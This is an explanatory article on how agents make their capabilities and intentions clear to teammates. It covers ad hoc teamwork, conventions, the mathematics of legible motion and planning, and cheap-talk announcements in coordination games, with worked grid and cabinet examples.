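# How agents make their capabilities and intentions clear to teammates

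## What an agent can tell its teammates, and why strangers need it

People, robots and software programs that share a task need some idea of what their teammates can do and are about to do. An agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, can provide some of this information by working in a way that reveals its plan or by sending a message. Researchers in robotics, game theory and artificial intelligence study how to design such signals and how much they help. The problem is hardest for teammates who have never worked together, because they have no shared habits to rely on.

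Suppose two agents, A and B, meet for the first time to assemble a flat-packed cabinet with a frame and a set of drawers. The work goes well only if one agent builds the frame while the other builds the drawers. A does not know whether B can lift a side panel or use a screwdriver, or which part B will start on, and B knows just as little about A. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) uses a similar cabinet to show how much the order of work can reveal. An agent that collects every piece of the frame before assembling any of it makes it fairly clear that it has taken the frame and left the drawers to its partner. An agent that fetches each piece as it needs it builds the same frame, but gives its partner less evidence of its plan while it works.

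### Capability, intention and the choice of a joint action

A faces three uncertainties. A is unsure of B's capability, which is what B is able to do, and of B's intention, which is the goal or plan B is pursuing now. A is also unsure which joint action the pair will settle on. A joint action is a combination of actions, one from each agent, whose result depends on both. The cabinet allows two good joint actions (A works on the frame and B on the drawers, or the reverse), and nothing about the cabinet makes one better than the other.

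A payoff table, the basic tool of game theory, helps distinguish these. It lists every combination of choices and what each agent gets from it. Here, an agent gets 1 for a finished cabinet and 0 for a mess, and A's payoff is listed before B's.

| | B builds the frame | B builds the drawers |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds the frame** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A builds the drawers** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two cells with 1s are equilibria because neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. This is a coordination game, meaning that several joint actions work but the result is bad if the agents' choices do not fit together.

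B's capability determines which entries in the table are correct. If B cannot lift the side panels, the cell where B builds the frame and A builds the drawers should hold 0, 0, and B may know this while A does not. B's intention is the column B currently plans to choose. The joint action is the cell that results from both agents' choices.

Resolving one uncertainty can leave others in place. If A knows B's skills fully, and B can build either part, there are still two good ways to divide the work, and A doesn't know which part B intends to build. If B announces that it will build the frame, A knows B's intention, but B may still drop the first panel. And if A was about to build the frame too, the announcement only exposes the clash, and one of them has to give way. An instruction sheet that assigns the frame to B and the drawers to A settles the joint action, but it isn't evidence that B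 can lift a panel or has read the sheet.

This separation has a limit, because capability can settle the choice if only one workable combination is left, as when A knows that B cannot lift the panels. Often several are left. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of a professional kitchen where most cooks can chop and sauté but only some can use a specialised tool. The cooks' skills determine which joint strategies are available, but the team still has to commit to one. A new cook can fit in with the existing division of work or push for a better one, but pushing only helps if the others can change.

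Teammates can know what everyone wants and still fail to coordinate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a coordination game. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 0 regardless, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunters know these payoffs and would prefer to hunt the stag together. But both going for hares is also an equilibrium, and the stag is worth trying only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than about 55 per cent likely to join. Lifting a heavy cabinet frame is similar, since it is fine with two people but painful alone. A hunter who can say "stag" and be understood may remove the doubt, even though the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't change the payoffs or bind anyone.

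### Signals in the work and signals beside it

B can inform A through an implicit signal, which is information carried by ordinary task behaviour, such as the order in which B picks up the pieces. B can also send an explicit signal, which is a message, display or declaration meant to inform A.

Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit signals in different places. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) describes two definitions. Some researchers call a signal explicit if the sender means to inform. Others also require it to be unambiguous, and call information implicit when it is part of an action and needs context to interpret. In the cabinet example, suppose B gathers the frame pieces early precisely so that A will notice. Judged by purpose, the signal is explicit, even though B is only doing its own job. The channel is a steadier guide.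 Gathering pieces is task behaviour, so the signal is implicit whatever B intended. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) similarly treats a trained agent's position, as teammates observe it, as an implicit signal, whether or not the agent meant to inform them.

People seem to use both explicit and implicit coordination, starting with the explicit. *Explicit and Implicit Coordination of Joint Action*, a study of strangers assembling a TV cart, comes close to the cabinet case. Before they began, and again before major steps, the partners used a photo of the finished cart, speech and gesture to agree on what they were building. Most of the remaining coordination was implicit. Each action advanced the assembly and also informed the partner, who could interpret it in light of what they had agreed. These strangers were people, though, and presumably had a good deal of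 shared experience, which two machines from different makers may lack.

An agent can also convey its capabilities through either behaviour or explicit signals. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a footballer who joins a pick-up game in a country whose language she does not speak. Early on, she may do well to kick with her left foot or pass very precisely so that her new teammates learn how to use her skills. Work on explicit signals often focuses more on plans than abilities. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an agent might communicate into its current state, its reasoning and its planned actions. A warning light and a path projected on the floor both fit these categories, but a statement of ability such as "I can lift ten kilos at most" has no obvious place in them.

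### How an action changes a belief

An implicit signal works by changing A's belief as B acts. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation, or the probability of each action if chance is involved. A does not know B's policy, but can imagine the policies a frame builder and a drawer builder would follow. A can then update its belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

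Say A starts at even odds, and thinks that a frame builder reaches for a side panel with probability 0.8 and a drawer builder with probability 0.2. B picks up one panel and then another. If each pickup depends only on B's plan, A's probability that B is building the frame goes as follows:

After one panel: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

After two panels: (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

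If B had picked up the screwdriver, which both plans need equally, A's estimate would have stayed at 0.5. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) found in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* that this kind of updating is the dominant approach among methods that sort unfamiliar teammates into types, where each type is a policy. The hypotheses can be about what B can do as well as what B is planning.

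The 0.8 and the 0.2 are A's assumptions, and B cannot see them. If B wants A to understand, B has to guess how A interprets what it sees. That guess is B's observer model, and if it is wrong, A can misread even a carefully chosen signal.

Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer an agent's goal from the part of its behaviour seen so far. In the example, it is how fast A's 0.5 rises towards 1. Predictability is how well the behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People take trouble to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl and be surprised by anything neater. The two properties can conflict. A robot hand that reaches straight for one of two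 neighbouring objects is predictable to anyone who knows its target, but leaves a bystander unsure which object it is after. If the hand swings wide of the wrong object, the bystander can tell sooner, but the path looks odd to someone who already knew the target.

### Partners who trained together, and strangers

Stone and colleagues challenged AI researchers to work on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with strangers it has not trained with or agreed conventions with beforehand. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls in a park. Several bystanders run to help, but they don't all share a language, and none knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast. Their interests are fully aligned, but they still have to find out who should do what.

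Mirsky and colleagues list the assumptions behind the problem: the agent has had no chance to coordinate in advance, everyone shares a common objective, and the agent can influence what its teammates do but cannot alter their policies. For example, B cannot reprogram A, but it can influence A by picking up the side panels where A will see. The survey also assumes that every teammate has some useful skill, so A can assume that B has one but doesn't know what it is.

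Agents that train together can avoid most of this. Over many rounds, A and B might develop a habit where whoever stands nearer the door builds the frame. Such a habit is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, describes a convention as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Here, a step towards the door comes to mean "I'll build the frame", which a newcomer could not discover by studying the cabinet.

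*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the difficulty to a game with ten identical levers. Two players each pull one and score a point only if they choose the same lever. Partners who train together can settle on a lever and match every time, while strangers choosing at random match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, a pair trained together for the highest score would never pick it, but strangers who reason alike should both pull it because it is the only one that stands out.

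The same researchers also found this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and depends on hints about colour or rank. Agents that learned by playing with themselves averaged about 24 points with their training partner, but 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. In one pairing, both agents could play very well and the hint was received correctly, but one hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". When Hu and colleagues shuffled the colour labels during training, so that an arbitrary colour code no longer helped, the average with separately trained partners rose to about 15.

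Conventions can also be public. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) computed the exact chance that each card played in 425 Hanabi games, nearly all between two people, would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, so the partner's choice of one hint over another evidently carried information too. The gap alone does not prove that the players shared a code, because a partner who simply pointed at playable cards would also produce one. Fukushima and Puphal's breakdown makes a code more likely, because the gap was 61 points when a player had just received a colour hint about one card and played a different one. The players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so two of them could meet for the first time and already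 share a code.

Even nearly identical agents can lack common ground, Dafoe and colleagues' term for the background knowledge that both parties to a message presume. Without any of it, a message means nothing to its recipient. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of the same language model half a maze each and let them talk freely. One copy gave positions as row then column, the other as column then row. The mismatch did not show at once because the start and goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), read the same either way.

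### Where the question comes from

Game theorists came to the problem by asking how players who cannot talk settle on one equilibrium. In a famous puzzle of Thomas Schelling's, a person must decide where to meet a friend lost in New York. Roboticists came to it because their machines moved beside people. Most robot motion, as Dragan and Srinivasa remark, was purely functional, which is ideal for a robot that works alone. In multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that deals with several interacting agents, Stone and colleagues considered machines whose makers never planned for them to meet, such as rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world.

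Dafoe and colleagues drew on all these fields for a research agenda in December 2020. They name four things that cooperation needs: understanding of other agents, communication, commitment (the ability to make a credible promise or threat) and institutions such as norms and laws. They say agents can often learn through communication what they would struggle to learn by watching. In one of their examples, a self-driving car waiting in a narrow car park for someone ahead to pull out has to let the cars behind know why it is idle. Communication works less well as interests diverge, because an agent may then gain by misleading its partner, and commitments can help when communication fails. Although the agenda includes capabilities among the things agents should understand about one another, its detailed discussion of understanding has headings for the world, behaviour, preferences and beliefs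 about beliefs, but not for capabilities.

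## How an action reveals a goal: the mathematics of legible behaviour

In the cabinet example, A assumed how likely each kind of builder was to reach for a side panel. In papers from 2013 and 2014, Dragan and Srinivasa worked out how a robot could derive these probabilities from a cost function and then choose a movement that makes its goal clear early. Later methods for planners and learning agents use the same idea but make different assumptions about the observer.

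### Two guesses in opposite directions

Legibility concerns inferring an agent's goal from its actions. For example, an observer who sees someone pour coffee beans into a grinder can guess that the person wants coffee. Predictability concerns the reverse inference, as when an observer who already knows that the person wants coffee guesses that beans will go into the grinder.

Both guesses depend on what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. They describe efficiency with a cost function C, which gives every path a number that is lower for more efficient paths. C could be the length of the path, for example. Because C describes the observer's expectations, it may differ from what is really cheap for the robot. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and predictability falls off exponentially from there:

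predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The guess from action to goal takes more work. Say the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, and the observer wonders which goal G it is heading for. Bayes' rule needs the probability that a robot bound for G would have started out like this. Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path from S to G, with costlier paths exponentially less likely, and ask what share of the total probability belongs to paths that begin with the stretch the observer has seen. Adding up all the possible endings is usually impractical, so they approximate the sum using only the cheapest one. If V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, the answer is

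P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The formula compares the effort of two trips to G. The best trip that begins with the robot's path so far takes C(path so far) + V_G(Q), and the best possible trip from the starting point takes V_G(S). The difference is the effort the robot has wasted if G is its goal. Each unit of wasted effort divides G's weight by about 2.7, so an observer who initially considers all goals equally likely will favour the one for which the robot has wasted the least effort.

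A legible path makes the true goal, G*, probable early on. The legibility score therefore averages that probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early parts:

legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is how long the movement takes, so that the weight falls steadily to zero.

### Six steps on a grid

Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on a grid and moves one square at a time. It could be heading for (−2,4) or (2,4), and the observer initially considers them equally likely. The true goal is (2,4). If C is the number of steps, V_G(S) is 6 for both goals.

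After one step east the agent is at (1,0), five steps from the true goal and seven from the other. If it is going to (2,4), it has wasted nothing. If it is going to (−2,4), it has wasted 1 + 7 − 6 = 2 steps. So the observer gives the true goal a probability of

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

A step north from the start wastes nothing for either goal and leaves the observer at 0.50. Here is what happens if the agent goes north four times and then east, and if it goes east twice and then north:

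| Step | Weight | North first | East first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The weights add up to 15, so the legibility scores are

North first: (14 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.88) / 15 ≈ 0.53

East first: (5 × 0.88 + 10 × 0.98) / 15 ≈ 0.95

Both paths take six steps, so they are equally predictable. The agent makes its goal clearer just by changing the order of its moves, as the cabinet builder does by gathering all the frame pieces first. Going further east to (3,0) would make the trip longer without making the goal any clearer. The wrong goal would still be only four steps further away than the right one, so the observer's confidence would stay at 0.98.

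### When clarity needs a longer path

In open space there is often only one optimal path. In Dragan and Srinivasa's running example, the optimal path minimizes half the squared speed, added up over the movement, which makes it a straight line at constant speed.

Put the same start and goals in open space and, to keep things simple, give every trip one unit of time. V_G(Q) is then half the squared distance from Q to G. If x is how far east of the start the agent is, the algebra reduces to

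P(true goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x))

So only x matters, and the sooner the agent moves east, the sooner the observer understands its goal. A path that bulges eastwards gains x faster than a straight line to (2,4), but has to curve back. The table compares three paths of the form x = 2t + at(1 − t), y = 4t, as t runs from 0 to 1.

| Path | Length | Cost C | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (a = 0) | 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.85 |
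| Gentle bulge (a = 4) | 4.9 | 12.7 | 0.94 |
| Wide bulge (a = 8) | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.96 |

The gentle bulge is about a tenth longer than the straight line and considerably clearer, but about 14 times less predictable by the predictability formula. The wide bulge is much less efficient than the gentle one and only slightly clearer.

Dragan and Srinivasa's robot finds such paths by starting with the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. The optimisation produces the kind of exaggeration that animators have long used to make a character's intention clear, although nobody programmed exaggeration into the robot. The gain can be small, though. For the hand of HERB, their two-armed robot, swinging wide raised the computed legibility score only from 0.63 to 0.67, while the predictability score fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

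An exaggerated path works mainly because it is a bad path to the other goals. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* and note that a robot can make its true goal more probable either by moving as expected for that goal or by moving unexpectedly for all the others. The robot has to exaggerate more when the goals are close together or close to the robot. It may also pass nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect in order to keep away from the wrong goal.

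Sometimes an agent can't make its goal clearer by exaggerating its path. Suppose there is a third goal at (0,4), between the other two, and the agent is going there. Leaning either way would point to one of the outer goals, so the most legible path is the straight one. Under the squared-speed cost, the probability the observer gives the middle goal stays at one in three along the whole path.

A legible path can also be one the robot cannot follow. Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, optimised the path of a simulated industrial arm's tip through space, and the arm could not follow the second half of it. When Faria optimised the arm's joint angles instead, the curve was shallower but the arm followed it closely.

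### Why the exaggeration needs a limit

In the open-space example, the probability of the true goal keeps rising as x grows, so the optimiser never stops increasing x. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this happens with any two goals under the squared-speed cost. Pushing the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so a robot could take an absurdly long detour to reach a cup and still be rated as very clear.

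The model observer can only compare goals. C(path so far) has the same value whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when Z rescales the probabilities. A path that suits neither goal therefore doesn't lower the observer's confidence, as long as it suits one goal even less than the other. A real observer might decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else, as some people who watched Dragan and Srinivasa's most exaggerated path did.

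Their repair is to maximise legibility only among paths that are not too costly:

C(path) ≤ β

Dragan and Srinivasa call the permitted set of paths a trust region because they think the observer model can be trusted there. In the open-space example, setting β to 13 limits a to about 4.2, so the agent settles on a path near the gentle bulge. The formula does not determine β. Dragan and Srinivasa look for the point where more exaggeration stops helping observers, and they expect it to depend on the observer and on how ambiguous the scene is. The bound keeps the robot away from the paths where the observer model is most obviously wrong, but it does not correct the model.

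Another option is to let the model observer doubt that the agent has a goal at all. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) adapt an idea of this kind from Miura and Zilberstein. The observer considers the hypothesis that the agent is acting at random, and the agent is rewarded for making that hypothesis unlikely. This reward encourages purposeful behaviour, which may not reveal the agent's goal. In a maze with three possible goals, their agent went straight through a spot consistent with all three, so an observer would know that it was going somewhere but not where. A legible agent would need the extra hypothesis as well as the usual reward for revealing its goal.

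### From paths to decisions

Many tasks are a series of choices with uncertain results. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, the actions available, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action. The value Q(x,a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

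Faria uses these values to build what he calls a policy-legible MDP. There are N possible objectives, each with its own reward function. The agent first solves the ordinary problem for every objective, which gives it the values Q_1 to Q_N. If its true objective is number n, it then replaces its reward with

r_legible(x,a) = exp(b × Q_n(x,a)) / Σ_m exp(b × Q_m(x,a))

where the sum runs over all N objectives and b is a constant that sets how sharply the observer tells them apart. This is the probability of the objective given the state and action, if all objectives are equally likely beforehand. The agent then solves the MDP again with the new reward.

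Faria's observer judges each combination of state and action by itself, ignoring whatever came before. This is unrealistic, but it makes the problem much easier to solve. Miura, Cohen and Zilberstein had earlier designed a legible MDP in which the observer's belief carries over from one step to the next, so the reward depends on the whole history and the usual solution methods no longer apply. Faria gave both methods up to two hours for each problem in a set of mazes. The earlier method failed on roughly 40 to 60 per cent of problems in most of the larger mazes, while Faria's never failed. When he varied the number of goals, the two methods produced about equally legible behaviour.

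The formula compares objectives but not the actions the agent could have taken instead, so the agent's position matters as much as its action. In the grid example, with a reward of −1 per step, b = 1 and no discounting, suppose the agent is at (−2,3), just below the wrong goal, and steps east, away from it. The formula gives the true goal a probability of only 0.12, because the agent is still much closer to the wrong one. An observer who considered how likely each kind of agent was to choose that step, out of the four possible, would give the true goal a probability of 0.82. The effect of position may be one reason Faria's agents keep well away from other goals from the start.

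Another of Faria's tests suggests that memoryless clarity may help observers who see only unconnected moments of an agent's behaviour. A learning program had to work out an agent's goal in a maze from examples of what it did. When the examples were unconnected moments, the program was right 80 per cent of the time after five examples from a legible agent or seven from an ordinary one. The difference was not significant when the examples formed one continuous journey, from which an observer can already infer a lot.

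A less intrusive approach leaves most of the agent's behaviour unchanged. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) defines a policy as legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. The method changes the agent's choice mainly in states where its preferred action would also be likely under one of those other policies. It allows the observer's model of the agent to differ from the agent's own.

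### Legible plans from ordinary planners

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to describe a task as a list of facts and rules, such as "the package is in the truck" and "a truck can drive between depots". Many programs can find plans for tasks written in PDDL. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, show how to get legible plans from these programs without building a new one.

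The method uses an existing planner to generate many different plans that all reach the true goal. For each plan, it estimates what an observer would believe after every action and averages the results. It then picks the plan with the best average after subtracting a penalty for length.

To estimate how probable an observer finds a goal, Persiani and Hellström divide the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan that reaches it and includes the actions seen so far. A higher ratio makes the goal more probable. On the grid, after one step east, the ratio is 6/6 = 1 for the true goal and 6/8 = 0.75 for the other. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula subtracts costs instead. With division, two wasted steps matter less if the whole task is long. It isn't obvious which formula is closer to how people think.

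Results varied widely across the nine standard kinds of problem tested, each with four candidate goals. With 200 candidate plans, no length penalty and an observer who saw everything, the plans chosen for delivery problems were about three times as legible as the shortest plans, by the method's own measure, but also about three times as long. In a block-stacking problem, the chosen plans were over six times as long. With a small length penalty, the delivery plans were 1.4 times as legible as the shortest plans and only 17 per cent longer, but a larger penalty removed nearly all of the gain in legibility. In an intrusion problem, the agent could not make itself any clearer.

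The very long plans came from loops. By repeating an action that signals its goal, an agent can keep adding evidence for that goal without getting closer to it. This is the same runaway exaggeration as in open space, and a penalty on length limits it as the trust region did. Rewarding predictability can also produce endless plans. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent only for taking actions the observer would expect, it could stay in one place choosing "down" forever, while the observer, who thought it was somewhere else, kept guessing correctly. Adding a penalty for every step solved the problem.

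### Learning to be understood by a teammate

A longer path can be worth taking if it saves a teammate more effort than the detour adds. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a leader knows which exit to use and a follower has to work it out. If the leader takes the shortest route, its first five steps fit two exits equally well, so the follower trails behind and the pair take 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can cut across and the total falls to 16.

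Liu and colleagues train agents to behave like this by adding a bonus to the ordinary reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, so a bonus for clear actions makes them more common. The agent estimates what its teammate believes before and after each action, and the bonus is

weight × (gap before − gap after)

where the gap is a measure of how far the teammate's belief is from the truth, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. One way to calculate it is as minus the logarithm of the probability that the teammate gives the true goal. On the grid, the first step east would then earn 0.57 times the weight, and the second only 0.11, because there is little left to explain. (Liu and colleagues write the divergence the other way round, which would make the gap infinite whenever the teammate gave a wrong goal any chance at all, so presumably their program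 uses some softened version.)

Without discounting, the bonuses on a round trip add up to the overall change in the teammate's belief, so a round trip earns nothing if the teammate always believes the same thing when the agent is in the same place. Liu and colleagues need this condition to ensure that a legible agent still reaches its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's observer meets it, because the cost of the path so far cancels out and only the agent's current position matters. A teammate that remembers every step might not, since a second pass through the same place can add evidence. In Liu and colleagues' maze, making the weight on the bonuses ten times larger made the follower better at guessing the goal but the pair worse at the task.

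The method also assumes that the agent can estimate its teammate's belief, which is a problem for ad hoc teamwork. The agent makes this estimate with Bayes' rule or a neural network. If the agents train together, it can ask the teammate directly, but it can't do this with a stranger. Faria and colleagues chose the policy-legible MDP for their work on teams partly because it doesn't require every agent to be legible. They first train the whole team to do the task well, then hold the ordinary agents' policies fixed while the legible ones learn to make their goals clear. The legible agents still learn with particular teammates, though.

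### When the observer expects something else

All of these scores measure clarity to the observer model, which can be wrong in several ways.

The probabilities also depend on how many mistakes the observer expects the agent to make. On the grid, each wasted step divides a goal's weight by 2.7, which suits an observer who expects few mistakes. If the observer expects a clumsier agent, and each step counts only a quarter as much, the true goal's probability is 0.62 after one step east and 0.73 after two, compared with the 0.88 and 0.98 that the agent expects. Lepers and colleagues call this setting temperature. In their experiments they set it very low, so the observer expects an almost perfect agent.

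A mistake about what the observer thinks is efficient can do more damage. Suppose a wall that only the agent can see forces it to start with a step west. The agent is still taking the best path available, but the observer's belief in the true goal drops from 0.50 to 0.12. Real observers can disagree about what is efficient even when they see the same things. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how HERB would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers, partly because people disagreed about what the robot's arm and hand could do. A robot could learn C from an observer's demonstrations, or people could get used to how the robot moves, but Dragan and Srinivasa think both approaches have serious limits when the robot has many joints.

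Persiani and Hellström suggest that the agent keep two separate models, one of the task and one of what the observer thinks the task is. Their example is a scout robot in a building full of toxic gas, with a commander watching its position on a map. The robot has found obstacles that aren't on the commander's map. It uses the commander's map to judge how clear each plan would be to the commander, and its own map to judge how long the plan would take. It picks a plan that is slower because it crosses some obstacles, but that keeps away from rooms the commander might mistake for its destination. The robot still has to guess what is on the commander's map. In their tests, the observer's model differed from the planner's only by lacking some information, so the tests don't cover observers with false beliefs.

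The observer may also be considering goals that the agent has not. Suppose the agent plans for two goals, but the observer thinks it might also be going to (4,0). Two steps east fit that goal perfectly, so the observer is split almost evenly between (2,4) and (4,0), while the agent thinks the observer is 98 per cent sure of the right goal.

Beliefs about capability can have a similar effect, through the prior P(G). If the observer doubts that the agent can do the job at (2,4), it may start by giving the other goal a probability of 90 per cent. One step east then raises the true goal's probability to only 45 per cent, and two steps raise it to 86. A clear path can overcome the doubt about where the agent is going, but it doesn't show that the agent can do the job there. In principle, an agent could use the same mathematics to reveal a capability, because the framework that Lepers and colleagues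 build on allows the hidden fact to be a goal, an intention or a capability, although their own examples of legibility are all about goals.

Finally, an observer may miss part of what the agent does. Lepers and colleagues put an agent in a maze where the observer could see only one row. On its way to the left-hand goal, the agent went to the leftmost visible square and returned to it several times before moving on. The observer could also learn from its disappearances, which meant that it had not moved to the next visible square. In another maze, where the observer noticed the agent only half the time, the agent took a longer route with more visible squares.

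When an agent has several observers, a single path has to make its goal clear to all of them. Faria calculates how the movement looks from each person's position and maximises the average legibility, but the resulting path could still confuse one of them. Yammanuru and colleagues score only the part of the path that each observer can see, and can give some observers more weight than others. In their method, the agent can also avoid observers who should not find out the goal, or lead them towards a decoy.

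Persiani and Hellström tried hiding part of each plan from the observer at random. In delivery problems, as the share of hidden information rose to 80 per cent, the legible plan went from being about 3 times as legible as the shortest plan to 1.15 times as legible. In the intrusion problem, the legible plan started with no advantage and rose slightly to 1.16 times. The planner in these tests knew which details the observer would miss. Lepers and colleagues' agent likewise knows everything the observer has seen, which they consider realistic when sightings follow a fixed rule, but it is harder to plan for a partner who might look away at any moment.

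## How announcements settle which joint action to take

Legible behaviour shows a partner what an agent plans to do, but it can't resolve a clash of plans, such as when A and B both start collecting frame pieces. Game theorists have worked out how far non-binding announcements, known as cheap talk, can settle which agent gives way.

### Two agents who both want the frame

Suppose the frame is now the better job, perhaps because the agents' owners earn more from it. Both agents still want a finished cabinet, but whoever builds the frame gets 2 and whoever builds the drawers gets 1.

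| | B builds the frame | B builds the drawers |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds the frame** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A builds the drawers** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

A and B are strangers, and nothing marks one of them out as the frame builder, so assume that both follow the same rule. A rule that always picks the same job guarantees a clash, so the rule has to involve chance. Let p be the probability that each agent builds the frame. A can expect 2 × (1 − p) from building the frame, which works only if B builds the drawers, and p from building the drawers. If either amount were higher, A would always choose that job, so in equilibrium they are equal:

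2(1 − p) = p, so p = 2/3

The choices fit together when exactly one agent builds the frame, which happens 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 of the time. Each agent's average payoff is 2/3, which is less than the payoff from even the worse job in a finished cabinet.

### One round of announcements

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies the same kind of dispute, between firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. The firms announce their plans before acting. Farrell assumes that they take the first pair of compatible announcements as the literal truth and ignore all others, as Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*.

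In the cabinet case, A and B each say "frame" or "drawers" at the same moment. If they say different things, they do what they said. If they say the same thing, they fall back on the equilibrium without talk, which is worth 2/3 to each. Let q be the probability that each agent says "frame". A can then expect

from saying "frame": (1 − q) × 2 + q × 2/3

from saying "drawers": q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2/3

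These are equal when q = 0.8. The agents insist on the frame more often in their announcements than they did in their actions, because they still have a chance to finish the cabinet if their announcements conflict.

The announcements fit 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. In the other 68 per cent, the agents' choices still have a 4/9 chance of fitting, so overall they fit 0.32 + 0.68 × 4/9 ≈ 62 per cent of the time. Each agent earns about 0.93.

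All this depends on the drawers being worth something, because an agent that got nothing from building them would have no reason to offer. *Notes on Item 30* (Rasmusen, 2001) calls the corresponding assumption in Farrell's market game crucial: a firm that stays out must do better if its rival enters than if nobody does.

### Why more talk does not finish the job

Now suppose the agents can try again when their announcements clash. If each agent's expected earnings fall short of 1 by s, then by the same calculation as before, adding a round at the start changes the shortfall to s²/(1 + 2s). The shortfall starts at 1/3 and falls to 1/15 with one extra round and 1/255 with two.

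| Rounds of talk | Chance of saying "frame" in the opening round | Choices fit | Each agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44.4% | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 62.2% | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 66.4% | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.996 | just under 66.7% | just under 1 |

Each agent's earnings approach 1 but never exceed it. A finished cabinet is worth 3 in total, so the agents must be finishing it about two times in three. More rounds don't help much because an agent that can concede later has little reason to concede now. With three rounds available, the agents have a less than 1 per cent chance of agreeing in the first.

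The figure of 1 is an example of a more general minimum. *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (Rabin, 1994) showed that if two players talk for long enough and reach an equilibrium, each gets at least as much as in its worst efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Here that is 1, the payoff for building the drawers. An agent can always stop arguing and let its partner choose. In the symmetric equilibrium, both agents get almost exactly this minimum, because arguing uses up nearly everything above it.

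The size of the disagreement matters a lot. The next table keeps the pay for the drawers at 1 and varies the pay for the frame.

| Frame pays | Fit without talk | Fit with one round | Limit with many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 44% | 62% | 67% |
| 3 | 38% | 49% | 50% |

If the agents value the jobs equally, they may keep choosing the same one for a while, like two people dodging the same way in a corridor, but they eventually choose different ones. Farrell showed that even a small conflict of interest rules out complete coordination in this kind of equilibrium.

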